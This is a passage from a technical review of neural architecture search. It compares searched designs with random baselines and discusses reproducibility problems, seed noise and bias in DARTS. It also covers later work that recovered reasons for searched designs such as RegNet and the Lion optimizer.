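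Across the 40 combinations of method and dataset, *RI* ranged from −3.44 to 2.87 and was negative in 13. Only PDARTS, a refinement of DARTS, beat random sampling on all five datasets, with an *RI* between 0.20 and 1.20. Results were most consistent on CIFAR-10, where seven of the eight methods had a small positive *RI*, perhaps because developers had tuned most of them on that dataset.

The training recipe affected accuracy much more than the search did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random DARTS cells on CIFAR-10 with a series of recipes. The simplest ran for 600 epochs with no extras. The fullest masked and distorted the training images, switched off random paths through the network, used wider layers and ran for 1,500 epochs. Accuracy differed by more than 3 percentage points between these two recipes, while the largest gain from any search on that dataset was 0.69. The best of the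 eight random cells reached 98.15% with the fullest recipe, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

The larger sample shows that random cells differ too little in accuracy for search to gain much. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random DARTS cells, whose accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a standard deviation of only 0.23 points. When they trained another 32 cells twice with different seeds, a cell's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, and the two rankings agreed only moderately (*τ* = 0.48). Much of the difference between cells in a single run is therefore due to chance.

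They also replaced the list of operations with a deliberately poor one, which included plain convolutions as large as 11×11. The average accuracy of random cells fell by just 0.18 points. Changing the number of cells in the stack, which people set by hand, had a much larger effect.

### Random wiring

A random DARTS cell is arguably not very random, since people chose the parts and the rules for connecting them. Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) loosened those rules in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*. They took three standard methods for generating random graphs from mathematics, wrote a program that turns any such graph into a neural network, and gave every node the same kind of convolution.

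Xie and colleagues' best recipe, the Watts–Strogatz model, places 32 nodes in a ring and connects each one to its two nearest neighbours on either side. It then redirects each connection to a random node with probability 0.75. They generated five networks this way and reported the average without picking the best, so this was random sampling again.

The five networks averaged 79.0% on ImageNet, against 77.1% for ResNet-50, a standard human design that needs about the same computation. At a smaller size, the random networks averaged 74.7%, against 73.1% for DARTS and 74.0% for NASNet-A, the best-known cell from the search by Zoph and colleagues. One evolved network, AmoebaNet-C, did better, with 75.7%. The largest searched networks also beat the random ones by about a point, though they used more computation and trained for longer. The comparison with ResNet-50 is not entirely fair, because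 the random networks had extra training aids, such as the random removal of connections, and Yang and colleagues showed how much such aids can raise accuracy.

The particular wiring hardly mattered. Networks from the same recipe usually differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points, so Xie and colleagues saw little to gain from random search. The choice of recipe mattered more, and the worst averaged about 3 points below the best. The only reason that, say, node 5 feeds node 19 in one of these networks is the random seed, as with seed 137 in Karpathy's chart. The reasons for the network's performance lie in the rule that generated it, which people chose and tuned by trial and error. Xie and colleagues conclude that human design has moved from the network to the network generator and that machine learning "has not been automated".

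### Where search did better

There is also good evidence that sophisticated search beat random choice. Zoph and colleagues compared their controller with random search on an equal budget in their own search space. The controller's best model was more than 1 percentage point more accurate on CIFAR-10, and its top 5 and top 25 models were also better on average. They thought the small gap showed that their search space was well designed.

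They measured that gap after only 20 epochs of training, however, and short runs can be misleading. In Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS, the cell that ranked first of four after 100 epochs ranked last after 600. How well short runs predict longer ones varies between tasks. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) covers networks that label every pixel of an image. It compares 20 designs from a trained controller with 20 random ones, and the controller's designs scored reliably higher in both short and longer training. The short and longer runs ranked the designs similarly, with correlations of 0.73 for the controller's designs and 0.90 for the random ones.

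NAS-Bench-101 allows a cleaner test because every cell in it has a score from full training. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training 2,000 randomly chosen cells and picking the one with the best validation score gave 93.66% accuracy on the test set, averaged over many repetitions. Regularized evolution reached 93.97% with the same number of cells. Picking the cell with the best validation score from all 423,624 would give 94.18%. The best cell on the test set scores 94.32%, but validation scores do not reliably identify it.

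So random search falls about half a point short, and evolution makes up more than half of that gap. Wen and colleagues did better still with a simple method. They trained 172 random cells, fitted a model that predicts accuracy from a cell's structure, and then trained only the cells with the highest predictions. After about 1,000 trained cells in total, this matched the result of validating every cell. The predictor must therefore have learned some real regularities about which structures work.

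Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) make the strongest case for search in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* They suspected that earlier comparisons had used too small a task and too narrow a search space. Their method, TuNAS, combines shared weights with a controller much like the one in ENAS. They tested it on ImageNet in three search spaces, looking for networks that run within a fixed number of milliseconds on a phone. Random search sampled only designs close to the same time limit. The table gives validation accuracy in percent.

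| Search space | Number of designs | One random design | Best of 20 | Best of 250 | TuNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | about 10²¹ | 74.1 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | about 10²⁸ | 72.1 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Similar to MobileNetV3 | about 10⁴³ | 71.7 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 76.6 |

Random search with 15 to 30 designs takes about as much compute as one TuNAS run, so the column for 20 designs is the fair comparison. TuNAS scores 0.9 points higher in the smallest space and 2 or more points higher in the larger ones. The average random design gets worse as the space grows, while TuNAS's results stay about the same. Bender and colleagues repeated each full search five times, and the results hardly varied.

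Two differences probably explain most of the apparent contradiction between these results and what Yu and colleagues found about weight sharing. During the first quarter of a search, TuNAS switches its controller off and often activates all the options at once, so that every shared weight gets some training before the controller relies on it. This accounts for nearly half of the improvement in the enlarged space. The designs in these search spaces also vary more in accuracy, so even a noisy ranking can separate good designs from bad ones. Single random designs had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.7 points, against 0.23 for DARTS cells on CIFAR-10.

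Bender and colleagues retrained MobileNetV2, a hand-tuned network, with their own recipe, and its test accuracy rose from the published 72.0% to 73.3%. MnasNet, a network from an earlier search that used much more compute, stayed at 74.5%. About half of its published lead over MobileNetV2 therefore came from training rather than architecture. TuNAS clearly beat random search, but it only matched the best designs already known in each search space, at least one of which came from a similar search.

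Bender and colleagues also measured what one group of choices contributes. ProxylessNAS had fixed the number of filters in each layer by hand, at values close to those found by the MnasNet search. Bender and colleagues replaced these values with the usual rule of doubling the filters at certain points, then searched again for the other choices. Test accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.5% or 74.0%, depending on where the doubling happened. The filter counts therefore affect accuracy, although someone who saw only the ProxylessNAS code could easily take them for arbitrary numbers.

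### Architecture search in current models

Much of the recent work on large language models starts from a trained model and looks for a cheaper version of it. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes how Puzzle, a search method from NVIDIA, compresses a model called Nemotron-3-Super. Puzzle lists several alternative versions of each layer and estimates the quality of each one. An optimization program then picks one version per layer. In simplified form, it chooses an alternative *j*ᵢ for each layer *i* so as to

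maximize Σᵢ *q*(*i*, *j*ᵢ) subject to Σᵢ *c*(*i*, *j*ᵢ) ≤ *C*,

where *q* is the estimated quality, *c* is the cost in memory or time, and *C* is the limit that the hardware imposes.

People again decided what the search could change. They let it vary only the mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small subnetworks and use a few for each word. They left the attention layers alone because these already used little memory. They shrank all the Mamba layers, a third type, by the same amount because the software that runs the model could not handle uneven sizes. These are sound reasons for the design choices, and an engineer could revisit the last one if the software improved.

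Other searches decide which layers of a language model keep full attention, which takes a lot of compute on long texts, and which get a substitute that needs less. *DASH* (2026) blends the options at each layer as DARTS does, but it freezes the model's own weights, so the search takes minutes on one GPU. The search stages of an earlier system, Jet-Nemotron, used 200 billion tokens of text. On a model with 3 billion parameters, DASH's layouts beat those from several methods that select layers by other rules.

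*Native Hybrid Attention for Efficient Sequence Modeling* (2025) found that the placement of full-attention layers matters about as much as their number. On a recall test, a model with 4 well-placed full-attention layers matched one with 12. Models pretrained with layouts found by the search also outperformed models with evenly spaced layers. These results are good evidence that placement matters, but weaker evidence for the search strategy, since random search over placements might also beat even spacing.

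Research on cell search also continues. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still uses shared weights to score cells, but it ranks the candidates again independently before training the chosen one. This is a sensible precaution given the results of Yu and colleagues.

### What is "the search chose it" worth?

A search's selection of a design choice is good evidence for that choice only if the search can reliably distinguish better choices from worse ones. In the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, search could do this only slightly. Most random cells perform nearly as well as the searched one, and a new seed can reverse the ranking of two cells. DARTS's selection of a dilated convolution for a certain edge is therefore very weak evidence that the convolution matters.

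The search space and the training recipe then deserve the credit for the result. The rationale should cover why people stacked cells, how many they stacked, which operations they offered and how they trained the network. People made those decisions and sometimes wrote down why, so the rationale is easier to recover, though their reasons can also be thin.

Individual components of an architecture can matter even when search does no better than random sampling. Yu and colleagues found that ENAS language cells were no better on average than random ones, yet Pham and colleagues made such a cell up to 8 perplexity points worse by swapping some of its activation functions. Both can be true if the space contains many good designs and each of them can be spoiled by changing its parts. The choice of cell may then need no special justification, even though one of its parts has a large effect on performance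 that only an ablation would reveal.

A search's choices are stronger evidence when the search clearly beats random search, as TuNAS did. But TuNAS's two-point advantage is the combined effect of all its choices. Only a separate experiment showed that the filter sizes accounted for a good part of ProxylessNAS's accuracy, and there is still no explanation of why those sizes work.

Puzzle's records could support a better answer than either ENAS or DARTS could give. For any layer, an engineer can in principle look up the alternatives, their estimated quality and their resource use, and see which limit ruled out the larger version. Those alternatives and that evidence are most of what a design rationale requires. The estimates could still be wrong, especially if the effect of shrinking one layer depends on what happens to the others.

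For a design that arrives without such records, random sampling is a good first test because it takes little compute. An engineer can draw about eight designs from the same search space, train them with the same recipe and compare their scores with the inherited design's. If the scores match, there is little point in looking for a reason the search selected that particular combination of parts. Engineers could adapt this test to the work of research agents.

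## Why did many architecture-search results fail to replicate?

A comparison between a searched design and a random one is only as reliable as the scores it uses. Other groups that tried to reproduce the published scores often lacked the necessary materials, and when they had them, the scores sometimes changed by as much as the claimed improvement.

Li and Talwalkar call a result exactly reproducible if the same code and seeds give the same number, and broadly reproducible if the finding holds with new seeds and settings. These terms are not standard. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025) lists several rival schemes, including one that uses "replication" only for exact repetition.

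Exact reproducibility helps an engineer recover why a search selected a particular cell, because the engineer can rerun the search, see the same cell win again, and log whatever the original run did not. Judging whether the cell was really better than its rivals requires evidence of broad reproducibility.

### The audit of 12 papers

Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers that had introduced new search methods since 2018 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences. They looked for the search code, the code that trains and tests the final architecture, the random seeds for both, and a record of any further tuning of that architecture. None of the 12 papers was exactly reproducible.

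Six papers, including those on ENAS and DARTS, came with code for both the architecture search and the final training. The ProxylessNAS paper came with only the final training code, and the other five came with neither. None of the papers supplied random seeds. For DARTS on CIFAR-10, seeds would not have been enough, because the code could give different results from the same seed. Ten of the papers also reported only the best architecture found, presumably from a single search.

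A paper's results can be correct even if it fails this audit. For example, in Li and Talwalkar's rerun, DARTS came within 0.02 percentage points of its published average error on CIFAR-10 and within 0.2 of its published perplexity on Penn Treebank.

A result can be exactly reproducible and still depend on a lucky seed. Li and Talwalkar released everything needed to repeat their random search with shared weights, so anyone can obtain its perplexity of 55.5, even though new seeds gave 56.5. Their six runs on CIFAR-10 had average errors between 2.85% and 3.00%, and they used the lowest in their main comparison. Karpathy's seed 137 is an extreme case, since rerunning the file should reproduce the lucky score every time.

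### Picking a winner from noise

Suppose a search trains 100 designs that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 97.0%. Different seeds scatter the scores around that value in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. For *n* designs, the best observed score is on average

*μ* + *σ* · *m*ₙ,

where *μ* is the true accuracy, *σ* is the standard deviation, and *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 designs, *m*ₙ is about 2.5, so the winner scores about 97.5%. It appears to be half a point better than the average design, although it is identical in quality to the other 99. With 1,000 designs *m*ₙ is about 3.2, and the apparent gain grows to 0.65 points.

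Retraining the winner with new seeds corrects the inflated score. The search picked the design because its noise happened to be high, but the noise in new runs averages zero, so the expected score is 97.0% again. The average of five new runs has a standard error of 0.2/√5 ≈ 0.09 points, small enough to tell 97.0% from 97.5%. This average has to exclude the original score, which would bias it upward.

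Reporting the best of several seeds for one design inflates its score in the same way, and so does an agent that reruns an experiment until the score rises. Li and Talwalkar trained each of their final CIFAR-10 architectures with ten seeds, and *m*ₙ for ten seeds is 1.54. The formula, with its sign reversed because lower error is better, closely predicts their best results.

| Method | Average error | Standard deviation | Predicted best of ten | Observed best |
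|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 2.78% | 0.12 | 2.60% | 2.62% |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 0.13 | 2.83% | 2.85% |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 0.08 | 2.73% | 2.71% |

Designs differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually real. The retraining experiment by Yang and colleagues gives a rough estimate of that part for the DARTS space. An average change of 0.13 points between two seeds implies seed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.115 points. Scores across the space have a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so noise accounts for about a quarter of the variance (0.115²/0.23²). The best of their 214 random cells scored 0.53 points above the average, and about 0.4 points of that lead should remain after retraining. But one cell's score changed by 0.39 points between seeds, more than the whole advantage of DARTS over random cells in the same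 study.

Most searches rank candidates by proxy scores, which are noisier than scores from full training. The noise can make a good design score too low or a mediocre one score too high. *LESS* (Gandhi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines shared weights with an evolutionary search. On the hardest of its three datasets from NAS-Bench-201, every run examined at least one cell from the top 1% of the search space, but the cells the runs returned were on average 2.7 points less accurate than the best ones they had examined.

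New seeds do not remove every kind of luck. A search that compares many designs on the same validation data may pick one that happens to suit those examples. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied this effect in published records of tuning runs, which are searches over model settings such as the learning rate. They define overtuning as

test error of the final choice − lowest test error among all the choices that led at some point.

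One analysis of tuning runs left out the 38.5% in which tuning had barely improved test performance. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, but in about 10%, the final choice did worse on test data than the default or the first setting tried. Overtuning was almost absent from one collection of runs and affected more than half of the runs in two others. Detecting it requires fresh data, and any rationale for preferring the chosen setting in that worst 10% would justify a mistake.

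### How DARTS came to prefer skip connections

Random noise should push different runs towards different designs, but DARTS also has a systematic fault that pushes them in the same direction. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS with its original settings on four simplified versions of its search space. In three of them, skip connections, which have no weights to train, dominated the resulting cells. The fourth included an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS chose this operation in five of eight places.

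The table shows the test error on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. A separable convolution is a cheaper form of ordinary convolution.

| Options on each edge | DARTS | DARTS with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Two operations, preselected for each edge | 4.66% | 3.05% |
| Separable convolution or skip connection | 4.42% | 3.41% |
| Separable convolution, skip connection or "zero" | 4.12% | 3.71% |
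| Separable convolution or noise | 6.95% | 4.17% |

DARTS reduced the validation error of the blended network, as intended. Zela and colleagues also built a tiny space of 81 architectures and trained them all in advance. DARTS came close to the best one, but after about epoch 40 its choices got worse, even though the blended network's validation error did not.

They traced the problem to the curvature of the validation loss. At the end of a search, DARTS replaces a blend of operations with single operations, which is a large jump Δ in the *α* values. Near a minimum *α*\*, the loss after such a jump is approximately

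*L*ᵥₐₗ(*α*\*) + ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ, which is at most *L*ᵥₐₗ(*α*\*) + ½ *λ* ‖Δ‖².

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to *α*, and *λ* is its largest eigenvalue, which measures the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. The jump from the blend to single operations does little harm when *λ* is small, but may make performance much worse when *λ* is large.

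In the failing searches, *λ* rose along with the test error. Across 24 architectures from the first space, the correlation between the two was 0.867. Zela and colleagues then stopped each search when *λ* began to grow quickly, and the last column of the table shows the results. Stronger regularization during the search, such as masking parts of the images or penalizing large weights, also kept *λ* low and led to better cells.

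The success of these repairs is good evidence that curvature matters, but it doesn't fully explain the failures. The final network trains from scratch, so damage from the jump does not carry over to it directly. Curvature also doesn't explain why skip connections in particular gain such a large share. Gandhi and colleagues write that short evaluations with shared weights can favour operations without parameters, presumably because a skip connection works immediately and a convolution has to learn first. Seven years after the diagnosis, their own method still halves the probability of a skip connection before choosing each cell. Without this and a similar correction for empty edges, the validation accuracy of the selected cells fell from 90.0% to 89.5%.

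Skip connections appeared in cell after cell because the search procedure was biased toward them, and in these search spaces they generally did not improve the result. The bias is the same in every run, so the pattern returns with new seeds and would pass a simple replication test. An engineer who saw the pattern recur might conclude that image recognition needs short paths through the network, so the engineer also needs to check that the selected operation improves the result.

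DARTS worked on the problem its developers had tuned it for. On its original search space and CIFAR-10, a more strongly regularized version did no better, with 2.95% error against 2.91% for DARTS. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the regularized version reduced the error from 20.58% to 18.01%.

### Tuning and training recipes

A published score depends on the training recipe as well as the architecture, so someone who copies only the architecture may get a very different score. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) provides a recent example. In its system, a language model designs a network and several alternatives for its parts, and regularized evolution then searches the combinations. On a classification task called Spherical, the resulting network had an error rate of 38.71%, compared with 66.37% for an earlier system called einspace. Retraining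 the network with einspace's recipe raised its error rate to 58.83%, which cut its lead over einspace from about 28 percentage points to under 8.

Jeong and colleagues ran this check and published it. Readers of the earlier papers often could not run it. Li and Talwalkar's audit found undocumented tuning of the final architecture in both ENAS and DARTS. A competing architecture trained with settings tuned for DARTS is at a disadvantage, and Li and Talwalkar say this may have hurt the performance of their own random cells on Penn Treebank.

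Search methods also have their own settings. Lindauer and Hutter had heard more than once that a method needs tuning before it works on a new dataset. They object that this only replaces manual design of the architecture with manual tuning of the search. Yang and colleagues tested eight methods and found no report of how long any of them had taken to tune. When researchers don't record this tuning, they also leave out the reasons for some of the choices that most affect the score.

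### Checklists and lookup tables

Lindauer and Hutter proposed 14 practices and turned them into a checklist for authors and reviewers. Three concern releasing code, including publishing it without tidying it first, because the time to clean it up may never come. Eight concern fair comparisons, and three concern reporting tuning, total compute and experimental details. They ask researchers to do several runs with different seeds and report the mean, standard deviation and seeds, to guard against selecting results that are due to noise. They sometimes had to run the same code several times to match a published result, which suggested to them that its authors "might have been lucky".

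One recommended way to deal with differing training recipes is to compare methods on a shared NAS benchmark. Such a benchmark consists of a search space, a dataset with a fixed training–test split, and runnable training code with its settings. A tabular benchmark, such as NAS-Bench-101 or NAS-Bench-201, also includes the score of every design in the search space. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) reports that building NAS-Bench-101 involved training each of its cells three times at each of four training lengths, for a total of about 5.1 million trained networks.

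Repeating an experiment takes little compute when its results can be looked up, so *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (2021) could use 100 seeds for each experiment. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) used 20. Both papers include answers to Lindauer and Hutter's checklist.

Shared tables also reveal failures that a favourable search space can hide. Gandhi and colleagues collected NAS-Bench-201 results in which ENAS and DARTS both averaged 54.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while random search averaged 93.70%. The identical scores suggest that both methods settled on the same very poor cell.

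The DARTS space is too large for a table of precomputed scores, so NAS-Bench-301 uses about 60,000 trained architectures to predict the scores of the rest. Methods with shared weights still have to train those weights, so a table speeds up only the last step. Researchers can also overfit to a popular benchmark. Lindauer and Hutter complained that CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank still dominated after more than 300 papers, and compared this to testing on a training set of two samples.

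Practice in 2026 looks better than in 2019, but unevenly. Gandhi and colleagues list every seed. They ran 16 pairs of searches, comparing results with and without their main innovation, then ran eight more pairs as a replication. The average gain was 0.53 points in the first 16 pairs and 0.67 in the next eight. On the larger DARTS space, however, they retrained each selected architecture with only one seed, and the main result they report is the highest test accuracy at any point in 600 epochs. This is another best-of-many score, which they disclose, and they report the final accuracy separately.

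The main tables of Jeong and colleagues show one run per task, with seed 42. They repeated six of the 17 tasks with ten seeds, and on all six the seed-42 result was better than the ten-seed average. On Spherical, the error was 38.71% with seed 42 and averaged 45.21% over ten seeds, though that average still beats the best published baseline of 48.23%. On Language, the single run reduced the error from the previous best of 2.08% to 0.49%, but the ten-seed average was 2.10%, roughly tied with the previous best. Seed 42 is a common default, and Karpathy's agent also started from it, so the better results were probably due to luck rather than selective reporting. A reader in 2019 would probably have seen only the single-seed results.

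*Curating Same-Family Neural Networks for LLM-Guided Model Improvement* (2026), which studies networks modified by a language model, takes similar care. It does not treat the data used during the search as an untouched test set, and its follow-up experiments retrain selected recipes with three seeds.

Conferences have also changed the incentives. *Introducing Reproducibility Reviews*, an announcement from the AutoML conference, argues that authors should have to demonstrate reproducibility to publish. NeurIPS has a 2026 track for reproducibility papers. This is encouraging, but a repeat of the 12-paper audit would be stronger evidence than a few careful papers and new rules.

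### Replication before explanation

In the example of 100 equally good designs, the winner will have some feature that most of the others lack, perhaps a large convolution near the input. An expert could suggest that it helps the network detect whole objects early on. If a design with small convolutions had won, the same expert could have praised its attention to fine detail. Both explanations sound reasonable, but the winner has no real advantage to explain. Yang and colleagues warn of this danger, known as HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), and blame it on a lack of ablation studies.

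An engineer should therefore confirm that an effect replicates before looking for its rationale. The cost depends on the size of the effect. If seed noise has a standard deviation *σ* and two designs truly differ by *d*, the difference is twice its standard error when each design has had

*k* = 8*σ*²/*d*²

training runs. With *σ* = 0.2 points, a difference of half a point needs only two runs per design, but a difference of 0.1 points needs 32. Li and Talwalkar put full training of a CIFAR-10 architecture at about four GPU-hours, so those 64 runs would take nearly 11 GPU-days, more than twice as long as the DARTS search itself.

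For many small choices in a searched design, nobody will spend that much. The engineer can record that no one has shown the choice to matter, so a colleague who later needs something simpler or cheaper will know that a replacement is safe to try.

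## What reasons were later found for designs produced by search?

Researchers have studied image networks, an optimizer, a rule for learning from rewards and an electronic circuit, all produced by search, to find out why they work. Some attempts explained much more than others. In the successful ones, researchers usually found something simpler that performed as well as the original design, and explained that instead.

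### Which parts of a cell matter

Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022), in *On redundancy and diversity in cell-based neural architecture search*, studied good cells in the DARTS space. They took the best 5% of the more than 50,000 trained architectures behind NAS-Bench-301, which came from random sampling and over ten search methods. Each architecture has 16 operations, eight in the normal cell and eight in the reduction cell, which shrinks the image. For each operation they computed its operation importance,

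*OI* = (1/*n*) Σₖ *y*(*a*ₖ) − *y*(*a*),

where *y* is accuracy, *a* is the architecture and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are its neighbours. A neighbour differs from *a* only at the operation in question. It has a different operation in that place, or the same operation with one end attached to another node. If an architecture scores 94.5% and its neighbours average 94.1%, the importance is −0.4 points, so the operation is better than the typical alternative. An importance near zero means that almost any alternative would have done as well.

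This measures causal contribution. Training every neighbour would have taken far too long, so Wan and colleagues used the accuracies that NAS-Bench-301 predicts and then checked their main findings with real training runs.

Only a fraction of the operations had an importance of more than 0.1 points in either direction, roughly the size of the noise. To check this, Wan and colleagues deleted operations one by one from 30 of the architectures, retraining from scratch each time. When they started with the least important, it took six deletions on average to produce a statistically significant drop in accuracy. Deleting the two most important operations lowered accuracy about as much as deleting almost half of all the operations, starting with the least important.

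Replacing the reduction cell with a copy of the normal cell also made no significant difference, although searching for a separate reduction cell had squared the number of possible designs. Of the seven available operations, only skip connections and two sizes of separable convolution were often important.

The important operations also usually included a residual link, in which a skip connection carries one of the cell's inputs past another operation and the next node adds it to that operation's output. Such a link appeared in 98.5% of the top architectures but would appear in only about half of random ones. Skip connections elsewhere in the cell were not useful. This helps explain the DARTS failures, in which skip connections took over the cell, since a valuable operation can be harmful in the wrong position.

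Wan and colleagues then tested whether the pattern was enough to make a good cell. They generated 100 random cells in which skip connections ran from both inputs to the first intermediate node and every other operation was a separable convolution. The cells' average predicted error was 5.24%, and fewer than 1% of the architectures in the NAS-Bench-301 training set did better. They also trained two of the random cells at full size, and the table compares these with some of the best searched cells. They retrained all the cells for the CIFAR-10 column but took the ImageNet figures for the searched cells from the original papers.

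| Cell | CIFAR-10 error | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 2.44% | 26.7% |
| GAEA | 2.31% | 24.3% |
| DrNAS | 2.27% | 24.2% |
| First random cell with the two rules | 2.27% | 24.4% |
| Second random cell with the two rules | 2.29% | 23.9% |

They also edited nine published cells to follow the rules and gave each one a reduction cell identical to its normal cell. Six improved, and the other three got worse by at most 0.04 points, which is within the noise.

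Wan and colleagues removed parts from finished designs, but they also built new designs from the parts they thought mattered and got the same performance. This is unusually good evidence that those parts contribute causally. An engineer with a DARTS-type cell can now justify the residual links and the separable convolutions, and can stop looking for reasons for most of the rest. Both ingredients were already common in human designs such as ResNet and Xception, and the reasons were easier to find because the searches had mostly rediscovered what people already used.

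The result also depends on the task, which the importance scores alone could not show. A later revision of *NAS-Bench-360* (2021) repeats the analysis in the smaller NAS-Bench-201 space and confirms that each operation's importance is similar across three sets of photographs. The pattern is drastically different for NinaPro, a task based on signals from arm muscles, and for Darcy Flow, a task about fluid flow. Someone who knew the mechanism might have predicted this, but a causal contribution measured on photographs is known to hold only for photographs until someone tests it on other data.

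### Cells that won because they trained quickly

A search selects a cell because it scored high, but this doesn't explain why it scored high. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, found that five well-known searches had all produced cells with similar wiring. The cells were wide (most intermediate nodes read directly from the cell's inputs) and shallow (the longest path through the cell was short).

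Shu and colleagues rewired these cells at random and trained the results. The original DARTS cell trained faster and more steadily than its rewired versions, and training slowed as the cells became narrower and deeper. One of the deeper versions failed to train at ten times the usual learning rate. When they kept the wiring and replaced the operations with random ones, training speed barely changed.

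They explain the difference with a simplified cell that has no nonlinear steps. In the widest possible cell, node *i* computes *W*ᵢ*x*, where *x* is the input and *W*ᵢ is the node's matrix of weights. In the narrowest, the nodes form a chain and node *i* computes *W*ᵢ*W*ᵢ₋₁…*W*₁*x*. A change to one matrix then has its effect multiplied by the others. If *L*ᵢ limits how abruptly the gradient for *W*ᵢ can change in the wide cell, the limit in the narrow cell is

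*λ*₁*λ*₂…*λ*ᵢ₋₁ · *L*ᵢ,

where *λ*ⱼ is the largest eigenvalue of *W*ⱼ. With four nodes and eigenvalues of 1.5, the limit for the last node is 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times as high. Gradients that change abruptly make large training steps risky. Shu and colleagues derive a similar result for the noise in the gradients, and their measurements on real cells agree with both.

The searches judged their candidates after short training or with shared weights, so a cell that learned quickly had an advantage. That advantage should mostly disappear with full training. When fully trained, some randomly rewired versions were more accurate than the original for every search except the one that produced AmoebaNet. Shu and colleagues also rewired the five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible. Error fell for all five on CIFAR-100 but rose for all five on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes,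 and for four of the five on CIFAR-10.

This work recovered a reason why the searches selected wide cells, which is that they train quickly, and a mechanism that explains the quick training. That is much more informative than "the score rose", and it counts against the design, because the people running the searches wanted accuracy after full training. The explanation is still partly an inference. A direct test would be to run a search that fully trains every candidate and see whether the preference for wide cells disappears.

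### Design rules from whole populations

A search returns one winner, and one winner cannot show which of its features matter. Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, therefore studied populations of networks. Their networks have four stages, and each stage has four settings:

- the number of blocks
- their width, which is the number of channels of data they handle
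- the bottleneck ratio, which is how far the data narrows inside a block
- the group width, which is how many channels each convolution combines

That makes 16 free numbers and about 10¹⁸ designs, as many as in the DARTS space.

Radosavovic and colleagues drew 500 random networks that needed similar amounts of computation, trained each for only ten epochs on ImageNet, and calculated

*F*(*e*) = the share of networks with an error below *e*.

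They then restricted the space, drew another 500 networks and compared the two curves. If the curve stayed where it was, the options they had removed were useless, and if *F* rose, the restriction had removed mostly bad designs. The training runs were short, so each population of 500 took about as much computation as training five ResNet-50s.

| Restriction added | Effect on errors | Designs left |
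|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Same bottleneck ratio in every stage | Almost none | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Same group width in every stage | Almost none | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Width never falls from one stage to the next | Much better | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| Number of blocks never falls either | Better | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Widths follow a rounded straight line | Better on average, and the best networks remain | 3 × 10⁸ |

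The last rule came from a plot of the 20 best networks, whose widths roughly followed a straight line. Block *j* should have a width of about *u*ⱼ = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ · *j*. Real networks keep the same width for several blocks in a row, so the rule rounds each *u*ⱼ to *w*₀ times a whole-number power of a multiplier *w*ₘ. With *w*₀ = *w*ₐ = 48, *w*ₘ = 2 and 11 blocks, the line gives widths of 48, 96, 144 and so on up to 528. After rounding, the network has one block of width 48, one of 96, three of 192 and six of 384. Radosavovic and colleagues call the resulting design space RegNet, and six numbers describe each network in it.

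The RegNet design rules came from small networks with one kind of block, but RegNet populations also did better than the original space with more computation, longer training, a fifth stage and other kinds of block. Some findings contradicted common practice. The best networks had about 20 blocks whatever their computing budget, and they did not narrow the data inside a block.

With the same training recipe, a RegNet built from the rules had an error of 21.7% on ImageNet, against 23.2% for a ResNet-50 that needed somewhat more computation. But the smallest EfficientNet, from a family that people made by combining architecture search with a scaling rule, had a lower error than a RegNet of the same size (24.9% against 25.9%). At larger sizes, RegNets were more accurate than EfficientNets and up to five times as fast.

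Radosavovic and colleagues recovered the causal contribution of a rule, averaged over many networks. This is more useful to a designer than the contribution of one filter in one network, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) teaches their results as design principles. They found that networks whose widths grow in a straight line tend to be better in every setting they tried, but they did not find a mechanism that explains why.

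People also did much of the work here by looking at plots, guessing at restrictions and testing them. The computer supplied random samples and scores in place of a search strategy.

### From evolved code to the Lion optimizer

The best-documented recovery of a rationale is for an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote the standard optimizer, AdamW, as a short program and let regularized evolution insert, delete and alter its statements. Random search over two million programs found nothing close to AdamW, and evolution beat both random search and a tuned AdamW that had four times as much compute. A full set of searches took about 3,000 days of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine-learning processors.

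Many evolved programs got better at the small tasks used in the search but worse at larger ones. Chen, Liang and colleagues therefore retested promising programs on tasks of increasing size. They chose this one for its simplicity, low memory use and strong results, so they recorded a reason for the selection that is partly a human judgement.

The raw program has 21 statements and looks odd. For example, one line takes the sign of a variable, the next overwrites the result with *v* − *v*, which is zero, and no later line uses that value. The table shows how people derived Lion from this program.

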